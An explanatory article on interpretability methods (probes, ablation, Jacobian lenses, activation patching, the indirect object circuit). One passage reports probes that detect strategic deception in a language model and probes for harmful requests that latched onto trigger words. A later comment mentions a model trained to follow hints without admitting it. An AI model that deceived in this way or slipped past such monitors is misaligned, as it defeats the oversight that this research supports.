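# Whether interpretability methods can identify functional organisation in large neural networks

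## What would count as functional organisation in a neural network?

The functional organisation of a neural network is which parts do which jobs, and how separate the parts that do one job are from those that do another. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Engineers choose the overall design and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. People therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Nobody plans how the finished network will divide its work, so researchers have to discover any division that exists.

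The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to identify functional organisation in neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's method to reverse engineering, in which researchers take an object apart into simpler pieces, propose a function for each piece, and test the proposal. An engine can be taken apart at its visible joints, but the paper reviews evidence that a neural network's working parts need not correspond to its neurons or layers.

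### How a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models. These models take in text and return a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, so "camembert" might enter the model as "cam", "emb" and "ert".

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later step reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A step reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding a new vector. The stream does no processing itself, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,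 describe it as a communication channel between layers.

Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token up to and including the current one, mixes information from those tokens' positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

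The layer's other addition comes from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. The block multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear rule such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

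Write hₗ for the stream after layer l. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer is

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

and substituting each layer into the next shows that the final stream is the starting vectors plus the output of every attention head and every MLP block. That sum is what makes it possible to draw the computation as a graph. Each component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) is a node. Since a component reads a sum to which all earlier components have contributed, an arrow runs to it from each of them. A modest transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 156 components and about 11,300 arrows between them. A circuit is a small subgraph of this kind that researchers believe carries out a particular task.

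A model's weights stay the same whatever text it processes. An activation is the number or vector that a part of the model produces for a particular input, so it varies with the prompt. Most interpretability methods measure or alter activations.

### Structure and function

The structure of a network is what connects to what, and how strongly. The function of a part is what it does for the network's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights knows the structure completely and can run the network on any input. This is far more than a neuroscientist knows about a brain, but it doesn't by itself establish what function each part has.

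Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a language model as a single giant formula, which would be correct but would not explain why a given prompt leads to a given answer. Saying that the model "only multiplies matrices" has the same defect, which they call the re-description fallacy. The model's graph doesn't explain much either. It has an arrow from every component to every later one, so it rules out very little, and how much an arrow matters for a task depends on the activations that pass along it. Millière and Buckner also cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads in trained models with little visible effect on important kinds of performance, although a wiring diagram would show those heads connected like all the others.

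The parts of a structurally modular network may not specialise in different functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this in an artificial network made of two groups of 25 neurons. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The task required each group to recognise its own digit and, ideally, to learn just one bit of information about the other. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were active, and computed a standard measure of structural modularity, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which runs from 0 for fully connected groups to 0.5 for isolated ones. Researchers would ordinarily call a network with Q above 0.4 very modular, which here means that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections are active. At that level the groups had specialised only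 weakly, and specialisation rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum. The network was tiny and was not a transformer, so the result does not show how language models are organised. It does show that one cannot infer function from structure, even in a network designed to make this easy.

### Four claims of rising strength

Reports that a network "has a part for" something can mean quite different things. It helps to separate four claims:

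1. Information about some property X can be read at a place in the network.
2. The part at that place is causally needed for a task.
3. A set of parts forms a module: one family of tasks needs it, and other tasks largely do not.
4. This division is the network's own, so that other sound methods would find it too.

Observation alone can show that information is readable from a network's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives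 an example from language models. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, one may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might produce some other signal that affects both the activations and the refusal.

To show that a model needs a component for some behaviour, researchers have to intervene on that component. In an ablation, they replace its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If copying one component's activation from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is" pushes the answer towards "Paris", that component carries something that affects the output. For the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues allow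 the conclusion that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt.

A part can also be causally necessary for a function without being specialised for it. A building's lifts stop when the power is cut at the fuse box, for example, but the fuse box serves the whole building. Showing that a set of parts is a module therefore requires a comparison across tasks. The classic comparison is double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain damage. Damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts the textbook case, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension. Both directions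 are needed because, if damage harmed only production, production might be the more fragile of two functions that share the same machinery. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) adopts double dissociation as its test for artificial networks.

A double dissociation is a good test for a module but not a decisive one. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that a single integrated system can produce one when the items in two categories differ in some other respect. For example, concrete and abstract words may differ in how many features of meaning they have, so that performance on each kind depends more on a different part of one shared system. A pair of tasks is therefore weak evidence for a module. Several tasks that require the same function but differ in wording and format are better evidence, especially if the same damage does not impair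 unrelated tasks of similar difficulty.

The claim that a division is the network's own is harder still to support, because several different explanations may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Statisticians call an answer identifiable when the evidence rules out the alternatives, or at least narrows them to a group that differ only in unimportant ways. To support the claim, researchers would need to state the assumptions under which their method has one answer, and show that methods with other assumptions arrive at the same division. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section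 stating such assumptions. Their sample was small and deliberately chosen, so the result may not hold for the whole field.

Other authors classify these claims differently. Joshi and colleagues use three levels: associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened on one particular input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses six, from a concept being present in the activations to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Both schemes grade claims about a single concept or intervention. A division of labour is a relation between several jobs, so the module claim needs its own place.

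The four claims do not form a strict logical chain. A part may be needed for a task without containing readable information about X, if it only supplies a constant that later parts rely on. A set of parts may also be needed for a task even if no single part in the set is.

### A toy network with six hidden units

A hypothetical network, A, has six hidden units and performs two tasks. It chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and it judges whether a sum is correct. Guessing would get 50% right on either task. A researcher removes one unit at a time, by holding its activation at its average value, and retests the network on both tasks. Here are invented results, as percentages correct.

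| Unit removed | Agreement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 97 |
| 1 | 71 | 97 |
| 2 | 68 | 96 |
| 3 | 74 | 97 |
| 4 | 97 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 66 |
| 6 | 96 | 73 |

Removing any one of units 1 to 3 lowers the agreement score by 27 points on average and the addition score by less than half a point. Removing any one of units 4 to 6 lowers the addition score by about 27 points and the agreement score by one. This pattern is a double dissociation. The natural next step is to remove each group of three together. If removing units 1 to 3 lowers agreement to about 50% while addition stays in the nineties, and removing units 4 to 6 does the opposite, the results support two modules.

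Network B has the same design but different weights.

| Unit removed | Agreement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 97 |
| 1 | 71 | 72 |
| 2 | 68 | 66 |
| 3 | 74 | 75 |
| 4 | 97 | 96 |
| 5 | 98 | 97 |
| 6 | 96 | 95 |

The agreement column is identical to network A's, so a researcher who tested only agreement would correctly find that units 1 to 3 are needed for it in both networks. The networks differ only in the addition column. In network B, removing those units also lowers the addition score by 26 points on average, so the two tasks share units.

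Network A's table doesn't settle what units 1 to 3 do. It includes only one task from each family, so these units might serve agreement in general or only this particular choice between two verbs. A third task, such as counting, might also need them. The table also rests on the assumption that single units are the right things to remove. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built a much larger table of the same kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They knocked out the most important neurons for each of 46 tasks and measured the damage to each of the others, which gives 2,070 pairs.

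### Localised, distributed and redundant computation

A computation is localised when a few parts carry it out and the rest make no difference. It is distributed when many parts each do some of the work, so that losing any one does limited harm. It is redundant when two or more parts can each do the job, so that losing one does no harm.

Redundancy makes ablation results especially hard to interpret. In network B, removing unit 4, 5 or 6 alone changes almost nothing. The three units might have no function, or they might all contribute to the output, with the others compensating when one is removed. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing the units in combination, but not by removing them one at a time. Six units have only 64 possible combinations, but the 156 components of the modest transformer above have about 9 × 10⁴⁶, so researchers test a small selection and rely on their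 method to choose it well.

Distributed computation raises another difficulty, since a job can be spread over every neuron and still be separable from other jobs. Let a be a quantity that only agreement uses and b one that only addition uses, and let two neurons hold the mixtures

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Setting either neuron to zero damages both tasks, so a table made neuron by neuron would look like network B's. But the combination (n₁ + n₂)/√2, which is a direction in the space of activations, equals a. Removing this direction makes agreement fail and leaves addition untouched. The two tasks are therefore separate, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

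Saha and colleagues found something close to this in a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step in time) trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. For a pair of tasks that shared no computation, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they removed individual units. It rose to 0.37 when they first searched for a suitable rotation of the activations, and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear transformation. The search looks for directions that serve each task, and a more flexible transformation makes a separation easier to find, so they ran their ablations on data held out from the search. It is a separate question whether directions found this way are the network's own parts.

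The rotated example has as many quantities as neurons, but the superposition hypothesis says that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one neuron stores two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), as the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means the first concept is present, and a negative value means the second is. Zero is read as neither being present, which is wrong only when both are. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in one input in 10,000, so rare concepts can share a neuron with few errors. The decoding has to be nonlinear, because the best linear reading of h recovers only half the variance of each concept. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that a concept is absent.

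Superposition would explain why researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for city names, date formats and pieces of computer code. Such neurons do not prove superposition, because a plain rotation also produces them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though one that affects which parts researchers should look for. Even proof of superposition would not settle whether a network has modules, because superposition concerns how concepts share space in the activations, while modularity, as Saha and colleagues point out, depends on whether one computation can fail while another survives.

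## What can be learned by reading a network's internal representations?

The least invasive way to study a network is to record its activations and work out what information they contain. Early experiments of this kind showed that the results can easily be misleading, and later methods also intervene on the network.

### Linear probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They gather a few thousand sentences, label each one singular or plural, run the model on all of them, and save the activation h at one layer, for example the residual stream at the word just before the verb. They then fit a linear probe, which has a vector of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a constant b. The probe's estimate of the probability that the subject is plural is

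p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the plural sentences and close to 0 for the singular ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

In an invented example, h has only two entries and the fitted probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence about "keys" gives h = (1.2, 0.4), so w·h + b = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. A sentence about a "key" gives h = (0.1, 0.9), so w·h + b = −1.2 and p is about 0.23. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies both correctly. The researchers then test it on 1,000 sentences that were not used to fit it. If half of those are plural and the probe classifies 930 correctly, its accuracy is 93%, against 50% for guessing.

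Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes through the network. If it climbs from 55% at the first layer to 93% at the sixth, the model may compute the subject's number somewhere in between, but the rise alone does not establish this. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the best-known study of this kind. It examined BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Parts of speech became readable in the early layers, followed by grammatical structure and then by coreference, meaning which words refer to the same person or thing. Older language software had performed these steps in roughly that order, as separate programs.

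*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for such a clean separation by layer. It found stronger regularities when it also took account of token position, the stage of training and the random seed. A more basic problem is that the curve shows where a particular kind of probe can easily extract the information, but the residual stream carries information through many layers that may not use it.

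### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task on its own instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

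selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested the check on ELMo, a 2018 language model that was not a transformer. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. The difference between the two scores, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than the one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Which layer appears to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on whether one compares accuracy or selectivity.

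Even a highly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Amnesic Probing*, by deleting what the probe had found and watching what happened to the model's predictions. To delete a direction w, they subtracted the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the example above, w·h = 2 and w·w = 5, so h = (1.2, 0.4) becomes h′ = (0.4, 0.8). After this change, w·h′ = 0 for every sentence, so the probe always gives the same answer. Other directions may still carry the information, so the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing.

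BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time when the whole sentence was visible to it. Removing information about coarse parts of speech meant deleting 264 directions from its representations, which cut accuracy to 62%. Deleting 264 random directions cut it only to 90%. BERT therefore relied on information about parts of speech, or on something closely tied to it. A probe was also 85% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. The deletion may also be incomplete, because a later layer might still recover the information in a nonlinear way.

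Work on current models has run into the same problems. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, and tested them on more realistic cases, such as a simulated trader hiding insider dealing. The probe transferred well, catching 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), however, found that probes for harmful requests did poorly on new kinds of data, and that simple counts of short word sequences performed about as well as the probes on the original data. The probes had learned trigger words and the style of an instruction instead of harmfulness. Testing only on held-out examples from the same dataset would not have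 revealed this.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only detect properties that researchers have thought of and labelled. Methods called lenses need no labels and turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The oldest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final stream into a score for each token. It works adequately in late layers but often gives nonsense in early ones, where the model may represent things in different directions. The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps that researchers want to see.

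The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each entry of the final residual stream would change if one nudged each entry of the stream at an earlier layer. The researchers compute these tables for a thousand prompts and average them over every position t and every position t′ at or after it:

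J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The J-lens multiplies an activation h at layer ℓ by J_ℓ, rescales the result, and applies the model's output matrix W_U. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector.

Because the lens averages over contexts, it picks out a direction's general tendency to make the network say a word and leaves out whatever use the direction has in one particular context. If a nudge in some direction raises the score of "spider" by about 1 in nearly every context, the average is also about 1. If it raises the score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero.

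The readouts can show steps of a calculation that never appear in the output. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the readouts, 21 reaches the top of the list first, 42 follows several layers later, and 49 appears only near the last layers. Patching activations showed that the same depths mattered causally.

### Is there a shared workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to argue for a claim about how language models are organised. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space from which many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether language models have something that plays the same functional role as this shared space, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

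Its candidate is the J-space, which consists of every activation that is a sum of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. At any layer, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the main causal test, the researchers measure how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

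Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The difference suggests that the model represents the animal before it has worked out the answer. The pattern may not be universal. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, includes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

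Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary probe tracks what a model uses. For each hidden step, such as "China", they built a probe direction without the lens by averaging the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average over all the hidden steps. They split this direction into a part that J-lens vectors could reproduce, which held only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they also stopped the J-space contents from changing in response. Most of the probe direction therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

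The effect of the J-space also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, in the J-space, swapped the name of each passage's language for another, such as Spanish for French. When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" was equally readable across these tasks, so a probe would not have shown which tasks relied on it.

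If the J-space is a shared resource, one vector should serve many operations. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across sixteen such operations, on countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them doesn't align with the vectors for number tokens. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

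In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Translation, summarising and sonnet writing also became much worse. The model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer within a passage almost as well as before. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, as one would expect if the J-space normally holds the intermediate results.

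They also found attention heads that seem to serve the J-space. They chose the 1% of heads in the relevant layers whose weights copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. In one task, the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model to report what it noticed. Zeroing the chosen heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while zeroing the same number of other heads from the same layers did not reduce them. In ordinary text, zeroing the chosen heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads.

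### Objections to the workspace account

The J-space is a set of directions running through the same neurons that carry everything else, not a separate part of the network. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but point out that the brain version of global workspace theory, which they helped to develop, predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections. They also note that self-sustaining recurrent activity is nearly absent, and that the paper reporting the J-space had not fully demonstrated "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

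Gurnee and colleagues found some further evidence of ignition by giving the model a blend of two country names, made by mixing their starting vectors. In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that processing changes around the depth where the J-space becomes active.

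A harder question is how many of the J-space's properties come from the way the lens selects directions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of a direction v in the averaged Jacobian is a product of three quantities:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how steady that effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. In the example of a nudge that adds 2 in half of contexts and subtracts 2 in the others, a is large but ρ_c is zero, so the lens does not detect the direction. Tests on four open models confirmed that the leading J-lens directions score higher than random ones on all three quantities. None of the three depends on how much variance a direction explains, which is why the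 J-space can matter so much while accounting for so little of the variance in activations.

A method that favours directions with large effects on later layers would be expected to find directions that grow. This may explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which they took as a sign that the model broadcasts those vectors. Ostrow and colleagues remain neutral on whether there is a workspace, and their theory does not explain away the split between tasks where the output follows a swap and tasks where it does not.

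That difference between tasks is stronger evidence than the amplification, because nothing in the construction of the lens refers to a task.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of a readout containing "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism or something else. In the first third of the network the lens returns mostly noise, either because the early layers hold nothing of this kind or because the lens can't read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens changes how sensitivities pass backwards through the network, so fewer errors build up. At the word "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th place. Deleting R-lens directions also damaged answers more than deleting J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested,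 although on the smallest models the R-lens read hidden steps no better than the J-lens.

Averaging also causes problems. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) observes that pairs of positions with large Jacobians influence the result more than others. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. In preliminary tests, it found hidden steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

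Replications on other models have mostly succeeded. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through the network made that word the top candidate for 92–100% of words. The exception is *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, in which the older logit lens predicted upcoming tokens better than the J-lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and all but one layer of GPT-2 medium. The author is a self-described beginner, and predicting upcoming tokens is a poor test of whether a lens reveals hidden steps. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every model.

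### Describing activations in sentences

A list of single words can't show how concepts relate to one another. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or to three separate ones. Several newer methods train a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The models are scored on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions start out uninformative and improve as the reconstruction improves.

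Researchers often express the error as a share of variance. If activations differ from their average by a mean squared distance of 100, and the rebuilt ones differ from the originals by 25, the text has recovered 75% of the variance. This measure needs no human labels, but it doesn't check each statement in the text, so a false detail among several true ones can leave the score almost unchanged. A description could also recover most of the variance and still omit what drives the model's answer. In the China experiment, the part of the probe that mattered most accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

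Errors of that sort call for a test in which the right answer is known beforehand. A reader's comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes an informal one, using a model trained to follow hints without admitting it. The J-lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour on held-out examples, compared with 0.690 for a method that only weighs how often words occur. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Text-generating interpretability tools trained on the same model gave the same answer every time once the commenter removed the model's written reasoning. The review recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses but is less confident about using it to confirm them.

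### Which of the four claims a readout supports

Reading out a property with a probe supports only the claim that information about that property is readable at a particular place in the network. Even this claim requires a control task or a comparison with simple word counts, because the probe may have learned the task itself or relied on surface features of the text.

Adding an intervention can support the second claim, that a task depends on what is at that place. Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT and removing J-lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5 both support this claim, since each experiment used random directions as a control. In both cases, the task depends on a set of directions, which may involve every neuron in a layer. Of the cases above, only the relay heads provide evidence that points to identifiable components.

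The J-space ablations partly support the third claim, that a set of parts forms a module. Removing J-lens vectors impairs one broad group of tasks and largely spares another. This is only half of a double dissociation, so the impaired tasks might just be more fragile. The other half would require an ablation that, for example, stops the model from continuing a passage in the right language but leaves it able to reason about that language. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. A workspace would also be an unusual module, because it is supposed to serve many kinds of task.

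None of these experiments establishes the fourth claim, that the division is the network's own. The J-lens, R-lens and J++ lens give different directions for the same concept, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds nothing canonical about the J-lens. The best evidence that the lenses approximate something real is that probe directions built without any lens affect answers mainly through their component in the J-space.

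## How is a circuit traced, and what does tracing establish?

Deleting a direction from a model's activations can show that a task depends on it, but not which components produce it or which later ones use it. Researchers trace a circuit to find these components. They change what one part of the network passes on, measure the effect on the output, and repeat until they have a subgraph that accounts for the behaviour. Millière and Buckner connect such experiments to an account of causation in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

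### Activation patching

Patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The first is called the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, although it contains no error. Only the noun differs, so any difference between the prompts' activations comes from that noun.

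The experimenter also needs a measure of the behaviour, and a common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. A difference of 3 means the model gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is", because e³ ≈ 20. The measure ignores all other tokens, so it tracks the choice between the two verbs but not how likely the model is to produce a verb at all.

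The experiment takes three runs. The first processes the clean prompt and saves every activation. The second processes the corrupted prompt. The third processes the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the saved clean one and lets all later components compute as usual. The effect of the patch is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 2, the score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the two prompts. A score of 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative score means that it pushed the model further towards "is". The scores of different components need not add up to 1. If one head passes the noun's number to another, patching either of them may restore the same part of the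 answer.

One can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring what is lost.

Patching a whole component changes the input of every component after it, so the result doesn't show which later component mattered. Each component takes as input a sum of earlier outputs, so with path patching an experimenter can replace one term in the sum for a single later component and leave that term unchanged everywhere else. This lets experimenters measure how components affect one another, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, singles out as the method's advantage.

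### The indirect object circuit

The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 of them, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

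A simple procedure solves the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sort them into seven classes. For the example sentence, the classes work as follows.

| Class of head | Position where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
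| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" from the position before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and passes on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Reads that signal and steers the name movers away from "John" |
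| Name mover | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

The researchers found these heads by starting at the output and working backwards. They made corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated and no single answer was right. They then patched the direct path from each head to the output. For three heads, which they called name movers, the patch sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, and a further test showed that they copy names. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared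 with less than 20% for an average head.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector from each position it can attend to. It then uses those weights to mix the value vectors from the same positions. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries led to four S-inhibition heads, and patching the paths into those heads' values led to the duplicate token and induction heads.

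Further patches showed that the early heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not what the name is. Changing only the signal about the position of the first "John" lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

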